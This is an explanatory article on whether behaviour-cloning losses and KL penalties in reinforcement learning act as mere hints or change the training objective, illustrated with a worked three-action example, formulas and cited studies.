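# Behaviour-Cloning Losses and KL Penalties in Reinforcement Learning: Hints or Part of the Objective?

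## Rewards, demonstrations and the terms added to a training loss

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions by acting and receiving numerical scores for the results. Designers often supplement the scores with examples of how a person or another program, called the demonstrator, handled the same task. A common way to use these examples is to add a term to the quantity that training optimises, so that the learner does better by resembling the demonstrator. Two widely used terms are the behaviour-cloning loss, which uses a record of the demonstrator's actions, and the KL penalty, which usually uses a model trained on such a record. The KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probability distributions. Either term can make a hard task learnable, but it also changes the quantity being optimised and so may change which behaviour counts as best.

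### Policies, rewards and gradient training

A state is the situation a learner faces at a given moment, and an action is what it does there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability, written π(a | s). After an action, the environment returns a reward, a single number that scores the action but doesn't identify the correct one. The learner gets no direct information about the actions it didn't take, whereas in supervised learning every training example includes the correct answer.

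The task reward is the score the designer wrote down for the task, before adding any imitation term. Summed over an attempt, the rewards make up the return. Chance can enter through the policy and through the environment, so the same policy may earn different returns on different attempts, and the usual goal is therefore the average, or expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

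Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, and the average is over the attempts that π produces. The original problem is to maximise J alone. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Several policies may be optimal, but at least one of them is deterministic, because randomising between actions can never beat always taking the best one. *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) notes that a deterministic optimal policy exists for the search problems it studies.

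Most current policies are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the standard training method to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient on the right makes action a more likely in state s, and the factor G measures how well the action turned out. The learner samples an action, observes the outcome, and moves its parameters along this gradient in proportion to G. In practice G is often the return minus a baseline, such as the average return of other attempts from the same state, so actions with below-average results become less likely. Over many samples, these small steps increase J.

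For a language model, the state is the prompt and the whole response is a single action. A KL penalty pulls the model toward a reference policy, usually the supervised model, which is the same network after training on example responses but before reinforcement learning.

### Why sparse rewards make demonstrations useful

If every attempt scores zero, G is zero, so the product in the update rule is zero and the parameters do not change. An untrained learner faces this problem on tasks with sparse rewards, where only a complete success earns anything.

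*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows training stalling on a simple puzzle. A small language model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named endpoint. The graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never produced a correct path at the start of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to improve the model, as did three methods that refine the credit given to intermediate steps or encourage varied attempts.

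Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about how fast the difficulty grows with the length of the task. They model problem-solving as a tree in which each of H steps offers B options and the reward arrives only at the end. Any algorithm that learns from reward alone must, on some problem of this kind, try at least B^H/4 complete paths before it reaches a 50 per cent success rate. With ten options at each of ten steps, that is 2.5 billion paths. When the learner can start from partial solutions taken from a demonstration, their bound on the number of attempts grows only with the fifth power of H. This compares a worst case with a method that has a good demonstration, so we can infer little from it about a typical task, but it explains why a handful of examples can help more than a great deal of unguided trial.

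Demonstrations help because they make the learner more likely to stumble on a success. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models only for reproducing one film quotation. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produced the quotation in 0.00 per cent of 10,000 samples before reinforcement learning and in 0.00 per cent afterwards. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples until it produced the quotation 42.8 per cent of the time, and applying the same sparse reward raised that rate to 100 per cent. Another model, Qwen2-7B, needed no examples to go from 3.52 to 99.9 per cent, so the starting probability did not have to be large. A third model, which started at 0.48 per cent, reached only 10 per cent.

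Easier training problems and partial credit can also help. Prakash and Buvanesh got their model to solve the puzzle by mixing easier graphs into the training set. On a competition mathematics problem, Clay and colleagues raised accuracy from about 4 to 92 per cent by giving partial credit for intermediate steps, compared with 10 per cent under the all-or-nothing reward. But a designer may not have suitable easier problems or a reliable way to score unfinished work, and recorded examples are often easier to get.

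Demonstrations can be useful even when they are far from optimal. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm with 100 demonstrations that a person had performed in virtual reality. One task was to lift a block to a target in the air, with a reward that depended only on whether the block was within five centimetres of the target. Random movements almost never grasp a block, and the learner without demonstrations failed completely, while the learner with them succeeded. On a second task, sliding a puck to a distant target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations reached the goal, but the learner still did much better than a policy that merely copied them. The method combined several techniques, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

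A designer can first train the policy to imitate such material and then train it on the reward alone, as Clay and colleagues did. The designer can instead keep an imitation term in the loss during reinforcement learning, and the two standard terms differ in what they measure.

### The behaviour-cloning loss

Let D be a collection of recorded pairs, each holding a state and the action the demonstrator took there. The behaviour-cloning loss is the average negative log-probability that the learner gives to those actions:

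$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

*Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) traces behaviour cloning to work by Dean Pomerleau in 1989. If the learner gives a recorded action a probability of 0.8, that record adds 0.22 to the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of 0.8. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.00, and the amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model minimises this same loss, with example responses as the recorded actions. For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements, designers often instead use the squared distance between the learner's action and the recorded one, as Nair and colleagues did.

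The connection with the KL divergence takes two lines. For distributions P and Q over the same set of actions, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, because the average runs over the distribution that stands first. Now put the demonstrator's policy π_D first, the learner's second, and split the logarithm:

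$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \pi_D(a\mid s)\log \pi_D(a\mid s)\;-\;\sum_a \pi_D(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The first sum depends only on the demonstrator, so it is constant with respect to the learner. The second, with its minus sign, is the behaviour-cloning loss at state s. The loss and the divergence therefore differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient and the same learner minimises both. Lambert derives this result for language models. This divergence is called the forward KL because it averages over the demonstrator's actions.

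The demonstrator's probabilities appear in the second sum only as weights in an average, which can be estimated from recorded actions. A designer can therefore minimise the forward KL toward a human expert without knowing how likely the expert was to take any given action.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty reverses the order. With π_ref for the reference policy, the charge at state s is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\big]$$

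and the average now runs over the learner's own actions. This is the reverse KL. To estimate it, a training program lets the learner act, looks up the probability that each policy gives to the chosen action, and takes the difference of the logarithms. That requires a reference policy whose probabilities the program can compute, which is why the reference is normally a model and not a person. In tasks with several steps the states differ too: the penalty applies where the learner goes, while the cloning loss in its usual form applies where the demonstrator went.

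The forward KL averages over the demonstrator's actions and the reverse KL over the learner's, so the two terms penalise different departures. The forward KL mainly penalises a learner for giving little probability to something the demonstrator does often. An action the demonstrator never takes adds nothing directly to the forward KL and matters only because it takes probability away from other actions. Under the reverse KL, the penalty is large when the learner often does what the reference policy does rarely. A learner that drops most of the reference policy's actions and keeps to one of the common ones receives only a small penalty. Researchers call the first tendency mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution.

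A designer need not pair the forward direction with recordings and the reverse direction with a model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) states the reward objective with a penalty toward the same reference policy in each direction, and Liu and colleagues combine a reverse KL toward a reference model and a forward KL toward a demonstrated solution in a single objective. Without a qualifier, however, "KL penalty" nearly always means the reverse direction.

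### Weights and annealing

Each term enters training with a weight that sets its importance relative to the task reward. With λ for the cloning loss and β for the KL penalty, the learner maximises one of these:

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\pi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The divergence in the second expression is summed or averaged over the states the learner visits. A weight of zero restores the original problem. The larger the weight, the more task reward the learner will give up for a closer match.

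Practitioners have long known that keeping the weight on a cloning loss throughout training has a drawback. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) says that the added loss provides a much stronger learning signal, but that with suboptimal demonstrations it may keep the learner from finding a better policy. A common response is to anneal the weight, lowering it on a schedule during training, usually to zero.

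Schedules vary. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, a method for training language-model agents, lower λ linearly to zero, reasoning that a competent learner may find approaches that differ from the expert's and score well. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), which trained agents in the video game Minecraft, started β at 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.999 at each iteration, with the stated aim of letting the agent reach an optimal policy. This halves the weight about every 700 iterations but never brings it exactly to zero. Liu and colleagues reduce the amount of demonstration instead of its weight. Their learner sees a shrinking share of each worked solution for the first 300 of 500 training steps and none after that. The cloning term covers only the visible share, so it disappears when the demonstrations do.

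### A decision with three actions

A small example shows what these terms do. There is one state and one decision, with three possible actions. Action A earns a task reward of 1, B earns 0.8 and C earns 0. The demonstrator picks the best action, A, only 5 per cent of the time, B 80 per cent and C 15 per cent. The reference policy has the same probabilities.

A policy's expected return here is π(A) + 0.8 π(B). Moving probability to A gains 0.2 per unit from B and 1 per unit from C, so the only optimal policy for the original problem is to pick A every time. The demonstrator's expected return is 0.69. The table lists the return of several policies and their divergence from the demonstrator in each direction.

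| Probabilities of A, B and C | Expected task reward | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 80%, 15% (the demonstrator) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.80 | infinite | 0.22 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.964 | 2.00 | 2.38 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.988 | 3.76 | 2.85 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | infinite | 3.00 |

Always picking B gives a reverse KL near zero, since B is what the demonstrator usually does, but the forward KL is infinite because the policy never takes two actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes. As the policy approaches the optimal one in the last three rows, the forward KL rises without limit, while the reverse KL levels off at 3.00, the negative logarithm of the 0.05 probability that the demonstrator gives to A.

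Suppose the learner maximises task reward minus a fixed positive weight times one of these penalties. Which policy is best now, and does it still always pick A? If the designer anneals the weight to zero, does the original problem's solution become optimal again?

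## What separates a hint from a change of objective

A hint is a training signal that changes how the learner finds a policy but not which policies are optimal. Imitation terms are often considered hints, on the view that the task reward still determines which policy is best. Whether a signal fits the definition can depend on its weight, and on whether we examine the objective or the policy that training produces.

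### Three tests for a hint

Let Π* be the set of policies that maximise expected task reward. Let w be the weight on an added signal, such as λ or β, and let Π*(w) be the set of policies that maximise expected task reward combined with the weighted signal.

The strict test requires Π*(w) to equal Π* at every weight w. A signal that passes can stay at full strength throughout training without changing which policies are optimal.

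Under the limit test, Π*(w) and Π* may differ while the weight w is positive, but the policies in Π*(w) must approach members of Π* as w approaches zero. Any signal that passes the strict test also passes the limit test.

A signal passes the outcome test if the final policy earns as much expected task reward as a policy in Π*. This is the least demanding test because it places no condition on the objective. Designers rarely know the highest achievable reward, so they often compare the result with a run without the signal. A signal can pass the strict test and still fail this one if training stops well short of an optimum.

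### Starting from demonstrations

Imitating first and then training on task reward alone passes the strict test, since the reinforcement learning stage has no added term, but the outcome is less certain. Suppose the learner in the three-action example starts as a copy of the demonstrator. B's reward of 0.8 is above the average of 0.69, and the learner samples B sixteen times as often as A. If the network uses a softmax to turn action scores into probabilities, the first gradient steps make B more likely and both A and C less likely. A's probability starts to rise only once C has become rare. A learner that started with equal probabilities would have moved toward A from the first step.

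Demonstrations can also determine where attempts begin, as with the partial solutions that Liu and colleagues analysed. The extra starting points change the average that the learner maximises. But if the learner can observe the full state, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the learner reached it, so a policy that is optimal from every state is optimal for any mixture of starting states. As long as some attempts still begin at the original start, every policy that is optimal for the mixture is also optimal for the original problem. There may be fewer optimal policies, because those that act badly in states they previously never reached are no longer optimal, but the remaining ones earn as much task reward from the original start as before. The argument is weaker for a network too small to act well everywhere, because training on the mixture may improve its performance from the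 recorded states while worsening it from the original start.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Reward shaping adds extra rewards for apparent progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle on a row of four positions, with a goal past the last one. Each move between positions loses 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 to every move right, a step right earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a learner for cycling toward a goal and did not penalise it for cycling away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

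Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of added rewards that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, or equally if it is 1. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with F added exactly when it is optimal without it. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an attempt of H steps:

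$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{H}\Phi(s_{H+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

The potential of each intermediate state is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The learner's policy can't affect the potential of the starting state. The final potential could matter if attempts end in different states, so designers usually set it to zero, or subtract it from the final reward as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* do. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the final term to zero.

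Klassen repairs the bicycle example with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. A move right still gains 3, but a move left now loses 3. The total extra reward is therefore 9 however many detours the route includes.

Because the cancellation holds for every policy, shaping also preserves the differences in return between policies that start from the same state, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Multiplying a potential by a weight gives another potential, so this kind of shaping passes the strict test at any strength. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may produce suboptimal policies, though it may be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

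Even potential-based shaping can fail the outcome test. Many learners keep Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner given potential-based rewards behaves like one that instead has Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. Given the same experience, the two make the same updates and choose actions with the same probabilities. Wiewiora points out that initial Q-values strongly affect learning speed. If they are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal even once. A badly chosen potential can therefore make a training run of any realistic length fail, even though it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

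### Entropy bonuses, constraints and optimal demonstrators

Entropy measures how random a policy's choices are, and many training programs add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. Suppose the learner in the three-action example always picks A. Moving a small probability ε to B lowers the expected task reward by 0.2ε but raises entropy by roughly ε log(1/ε). For any positive weight on the bonus, the weighted entropy gain exceeds the lost reward when ε is small enough. Always picking A is therefore never optimal with the bonus, so the bonus fails the strict test. At a weight of 0.1, the best policy picks A 88 per cent of the time and B 12 per cent, for an expected task reward of 0.976. At 0.01 it picks A almost always, so the bonus passes the limit test in this example.

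In tasks with several steps, an entropy bonus can do more damage. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, trained a learner on a chain of five positions. Each step carried a penalty of 0.05, and the attempt ended when the learner reached the far end. With an entropy weight of 0.2, moving at random earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step, more than the penalty, so the learner scored higher by never finishing, and it made almost no progress. Entropy in this task is at most about 0.69, so the bonus cannot offset the penalty at weights below about 0.07. When the program lowered the weight automatically, the learner eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more experience than learners without the entropy reward. In a simulated walking task, a robot prolonged its attempts by doing the splits on the ground, and it was slow to recover even after the bonus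 had become very small.

An entropy bonus equals a KL penalty toward the uniform policy (which gives every action the same probability) plus a constant reward at each step. The constant doesn't affect a single decision, but if attempts vary in length, the learner collects more of it by prolonging them. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, found that this constant made a big difference on Atari games.

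A constraint forbids some policies and leaves the objective unchanged for the rest. If it permits every optimal policy, the optimal set stays the same. The policy that always picks A has a reverse KL of 3.00 from the demonstrator, so it remains optimal under a cap of 3.5 but is excluded by a cap of 2. To choose a safe cap, the designer needs some idea of how far the optimal policy is from the demonstrator.

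Constraints on behaviour during training can also prevent the learner from ever trying the actions it needs. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, compares two rules on a four-by-four grid. When the rule bans two consecutive moves right, the learner can still try every action in every position by arriving along a route that permits it. When the rule allows a move right only after two consecutive moves up, the learner can never move right in the lower two rows, so it can't learn what those moves are worth.

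If the demonstrator is optimal, task reward and the imitation term seem not to conflict. When the learner can copy the demonstrator exactly, the same policy maximises task reward and minimises the imitation term, so it stays optimal whatever the term's weight. If several policies tie on task reward, the term favours the demonstrator's, which leaves fewer optimal policies but does not reduce task reward.

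Copying may be impossible if the demonstrator knows more than the learner. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a method for learning from both rewards and a teacher, describes a maze in which a goal and a trap swap places at random. The teacher, a demonstrator that the learner can query during training, sees where the goal is and walks straight to it. The learner can't see the goal but can press a button that reveals it. A learner that only imitates never learns to press the button. It follows the teacher to the last junction and then turns either way with equal probability, so it reaches the goal only half the time. An optimal demonstrator is therefore safe to copy only if its policy is also optimal given what the learner can observe.

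### The argument that an imitation term is only a hint

The case for treating an imitation term as a hint combines four premises:

1. The term sits in the training loss and not in the reward.
2. The designer measures success by task reward alone.
3. The weight on the term is small.
4. The weight will go to zero.

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues come close to making this case in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their student learns from rewards while an added loss pulls it toward a teacher's action probabilities in the states the student visits. They compare this loss to an entropy bonus, which designers use without intending the learner to end up acting uniformly at random. Likewise, kickstarting isn't meant to make the student converge to the teacher's policy. In their view, both terms are helpful auxiliary losses based on what is sensible behaviour.

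The analogy is sound, but it doesn't show that either term is a hint while its weight is positive. A learner can stop short of the uniform policy and still settle on one that is worse than the best available, such as the 88 per cent policy. Schmitt and colleagues also want the weight to reach zero after some number of iterations, so that the student ends up maximising only its own rewards. They describe kickstarting as a continuous version of imitating first and training on rewards afterwards. That two-stage procedure passes the strict test because its second stage has no imitation term, and kickstarting meets that condition only once the weight is zero.

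To assess the premises about weight, we need to work out which policy is optimal at each weight and what happens as the weight falls. We can assess the premises about placement and measurement without that calculation.

### Placing the penalty in the loss or in the reward

For a single decision, differentiating the KL penalty gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a)$$

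The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since the gradient of π(a) equals π(a) times the gradient of log π(a), the gradient of the full objective is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[J-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(r(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)\Big]$$

This is the ordinary update rule with G replaced by the inner bracket. Schulman and colleagues derive the same identity, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) writes the language-model objective in this form. Putting the exact KL penalty in the loss gives, on average, the same update as subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from the reward. The bracket is an effective reward that depends on the learner's own probabilities.

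A cloning loss for a single decision has a similar form. Its gradient is an average over the demonstrator's actions, but weighting each action by π_D(a)/π(a) turns it into an average over the learner's actions, provided the learner gives every action some probability. The loss then acts like an added reward of λπ_D(a)/π(a). The table gives the effective rewards for a learner that picks A 90 per cent of the time, B 8 per cent and C 2 per cent, with each weight set to 0.1.

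| Action | Task reward | With KL penalty | With cloning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Under either term, B now has a higher effective reward than A, so the next update makes A less likely. Because an action's effective reward falls as the learner picks it more often, the guarantee that a fixed reward has an optimal deterministic policy no longer applies.

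In tasks with several steps, the placement of a term matters. A term that acts only through the loss affects the choice in the current state but doesn't account for how that choice changes later penalties. Schulman and colleagues compare the penalty to a penalty on mental effort and note that such an update counts only the immediate effort. An update follows the gradient of the full objective only if the return also includes future penalties. Omitting future terms can help. Yu and colleagues solved the five-position chain by keeping the entropy term in the policy update and removing it from the estimates of future reward. This removed the incentive to prolong the attempt to collect more of the bonus, but the term still affected how the learner chose among actions in each state.

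Adding an imitation term to the loss but not the reward doesn't preserve the original objective, and the resulting update may not correspond to any objective at all. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues proved in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) that neither the kickstarting imitation update nor the usual entropy penalty's update is the gradient of any function. Without task rewards, the imitation update still converges to the teacher's policy if the student stores separate probabilities for each state. With task rewards, it can cycle forever, as they showed using a teacher that distinguishes two states the student must treat alike. Adding a matching reward for future imitation losses restores a true gradient and stops the cycling, but it also puts the imitation term into the reward.

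When a program estimates the KL penalty from samples, the penalty's effect also depends on where the program applies it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the reward arrives at the end of a language model's response, while the penalty applies to each token, the short piece of text the model produces at each step. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines moving the sampled penalty into the loss. If the program uses the plain log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), as the loss term, the term's average gradient is zero, so it adds noise but on average doesn't pull the policy toward the reference. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, this arrangement made several runs unstable, and the stable ones performed about as well as runs without a penalty.

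GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, puts a different estimate in the loss. With r = π_ref/π for the sampled token, it uses r − 1 − log r, whose average value is the reverse KL. But its average gradient is that of the forward KL at each token, as Shah and colleagues show, so the term acts much like a cloning loss toward the reference policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states that half the squared log-ratio does give the reverse-KL gradient for a single decision when the samples come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues compared the GRPO version with the plain log-ratio in the reward, which has the correct gradient for the whole response. At a penalty weight of 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B did better with the log-ratio in the reward, by a relative 6 per cent on mathematics tests and 19 per cent on science subjects outside its training. These results show that where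 a sampled penalty is placed can change what the learner optimises, but not that a penalty in the loss is only a hint.

### Measuring success by task reward

Shenfeld and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that achieves the highest cumulative task reward. Their main learner, however, maximises task reward minus a weighted imitation penalty, which they interpret as a form of reward shaping, citing Ng and colleagues. The penalty is reward shaping in the broad sense, because it is an extra reward that guides the learner, but it is not potential-based. Ng and colleagues' theorem that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies therefore doesn't apply to it. The penalty is the negative log-probability that the teacher gives to the learner's action, so it depends on that action, and a later step needn't cancel it. In the three-action example, where every action ends the attempt,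 a potential-based reward with the same final potential would add the same amount to A, B and C, whereas the imitation penalty is 3.00 for A and 0.22 for B.

When a designer measures success by task reward, we know which problem they wanted to solve. We need that standard to say that an added term made the answer worse, and a designer who also values closeness to the reference policy would need a different standard. But training follows the combined objective, whatever the designer measures afterwards. A policy that picks A 88 per cent of the time still earns 0.976 where 1.00 was available. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that a high weight can leave the learner relying too much on a suboptimal teacher, and they adjust the weight during training by comparing the learner with a second one trained on task reward alone.

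## The optimum under a fixed behaviour-cloning loss

For a single decision, we can calculate exactly which policy is best when the objective includes a cloning loss. If the loss has any positive weight, that policy gives some probability to every action the demonstrator takes. The loss therefore fails the strict test for a hint unless the demonstrator takes only optimal actions.

### One decision

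The learner chooses probabilities that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)+\lambda\sum_a \pi_D(a)\log\pi(a)$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so every action the learner uses must contribute the same amount per unit of extra probability. That amount is r(a) + λπ_D(a)/π(a), the effective reward under the cloning loss. Setting it equal to a constant c and solving for π(a) gives

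$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_D(a)}{c-r(a)}$$

The constant c is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Grill and colleagues (2020) derive the same formula in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They show that c lies between the largest value of r(a) + λπ_D(a) and the highest reward plus λ, so a program can find it by repeatedly halving that interval. They were studying AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which divides its search among possible moves in roughly these proportions, with a neural network's move probabilities in place of the demonstrator's.

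Multiplying both sides of the formula by c − r(a) and summing over the actions shows that c equals the policy's expected task reward plus λ. Combined with the lower limit on c, this means that the learner gives up at most λ times the probability that the demonstrator doesn't take the best action.

In the three-action example, A earns 1, B earns 0.8 and C earns 0, and the demonstrator picks them 5, 80 and 15 per cent of the time. The best policies are:

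| Weight λ | A | B | C | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.1% | 38.4% | 1.5% | 0.908 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 84.7% | 8.6% | 0.745 |
| 10 | 5.2% | 80.8% | 14.0% | 0.698 |

With a weight of 0.1, the learner loses 0.092 of the available reward, close to the cap of 0.095. This small weight has a large effect because its influence depends on the differences between rewards, and A's reward exceeds B's by only 0.2. Multiplying every reward by ten would have the same effect on the best policy as dividing λ by ten. A designer who calls an imitation term a hint because its weight is small therefore needs to know how much more reward the best action earns than the next best.

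The formula also limits the total probability of all actions other than the best one to at most λ(1 − π_D(A)) divided by the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Here, at λ = 0.1, that limit is 47.5 per cent. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar result for language models, treating groups of related solutions as the actions. When the reward gap is large enough relative to the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one group.

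This complicates the forward KL's reputation as mode-covering. At λ = 0.1, the best policy still takes C, but only a tenth as often as the demonstrator. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the direction of the divergence determines a family of optimal distributions, and that how many modes the policy covers depends mainly on other factors, such as the weight on the divergence.

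Some designers run a finished policy by always taking its most probable action. In the example, that action is A if λ is below about 0.13 and B if λ is above that. A learner trained to the optimum at λ = 0.1 would then earn the full reward of 1 and pass the outcome test, although its objective had changed. At λ = 0.2 it would earn 0.8.

### Actions the demonstrator never takes

Now suppose the demonstrator never picks A, and picks B 80 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. The cloning loss then adds nothing to A's effective reward, which is 1, so c must equal 1 if the learner uses A at all. At λ = 0.1, B gets 0.08/0.2, or 40 per cent, and C gets 2 per cent. The remaining 58 per cent goes to A, only slightly less than when the demonstrator picked A 5 per cent of the time.

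The loss does not rule out A, because giving probability to an unrecorded action raises the loss only by taking that probability away from recorded ones. This penalty grows with the weight λ. In this version, the best policy takes A with probability 1 − 4.2λ, which reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.24. Above that weight it never takes A, and at λ = 1 it picks B 88 per cent of the time and C 12 per cent.

These figures describe the best policy, not how the learner finds it. The records contain no sign that A is worth trying, so the learner has to discover that through its own attempts.

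### Demonstrator's states and learner's states

In a task with several steps, an action's Q-value takes the place of its reward. Here this means the expected total reward from taking the action and then following the learner's own policy. If the learner stores separate probabilities for each state, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\lambda_s\,\pi_D(a\mid s)}{c_s-Q(s,a)},\qquad \lambda_s=\lambda\,\frac{d_D(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

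in every state it visits. Here d_D(s) is the share of the demonstrator's records that come from state s, and d_π(s) is the average number of times the learner visits that state in an attempt. A single nominal weight thus acts with different strength in different states. If all the records come from the three-action decision but the learner reaches it in only one attempt in ten, a weight of 0.1 acts there like a weight of 1. The learner then picks A about 7 per cent of the time instead of 60.

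Some methods, such as kickstarting, compute the loss on the learner's states, so the visit frequencies cancel and the weight is λ in every state the learner visits. These methods require a teacher that can respond in any state, whereas a loss on the demonstrator's states requires only recordings.

States without demonstrations have a λ_s of zero, so the learner's best action there is the one with the highest Q-value. The cloning loss can still change which action that is, because Q-values depend on what the learner does later. Suppose a new choice comes before the original three-action decision. Going right leads to that decision, while going left ends the attempt with a reward of 0.85. The demonstrations cover only the second decision, and λ is 0.1. Under the task reward alone, the best plan is to go right and pick A, for a reward of 1. Under the combined objective, going right yields a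 task reward of 0.908 minus a penalty of 0.081 for departing from the demonstrator, or 0.827. Going left yields 0.85 with no penalty, because a learner that never reaches the second decision can match the demonstrator there without giving up any task reward. The best policy therefore goes left, so the cloning loss has changed the best action in a state without demonstrations.

Gradient training could settle on either route. A learner that usually goes right learns to earn 0.908 at the second decision, which favours going right. One that usually goes left ends up copying the demonstrator at the second decision, which would earn it only 0.69, so it keeps going left.

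Computing the loss on the learner's states strengthens the incentive to avoid going right. The learner then incurs the whole cloning loss each time it goes right, including the part that would remain even if it copied the demonstrator perfectly, so going right is worth only 0.766. If the update ignores future imitation losses, as kickstarting's does, the incentive disappears and a learner that earns 0.908 at the second decision prefers to go right.

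### How shared parameters spread the pull

A neural network does not store separate probabilities for each state. Training on one state changes parameters that the network uses in others, so the cloning loss can affect behaviour directly in states with no demonstrations. Huang and colleagues give the first-order approximation. When an update makes response j more likely, the log-probability of response i changes by

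$$\Delta\log\pi(i)\approx\eta\,A_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(i)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(j)$$

where η is the learning rate and A_j is the strength of the training signal. If the two gradients point in similar directions, both responses become more likely. If they point in opposing directions, i becomes less likely. Huang and colleagues compared correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for competition mathematics problems. Solutions that used the same method were much more strongly linked than those that used different methods, whose links were weak or negative. They compared solutions to the same problem, but the approximation applies equally to responses to different prompts.

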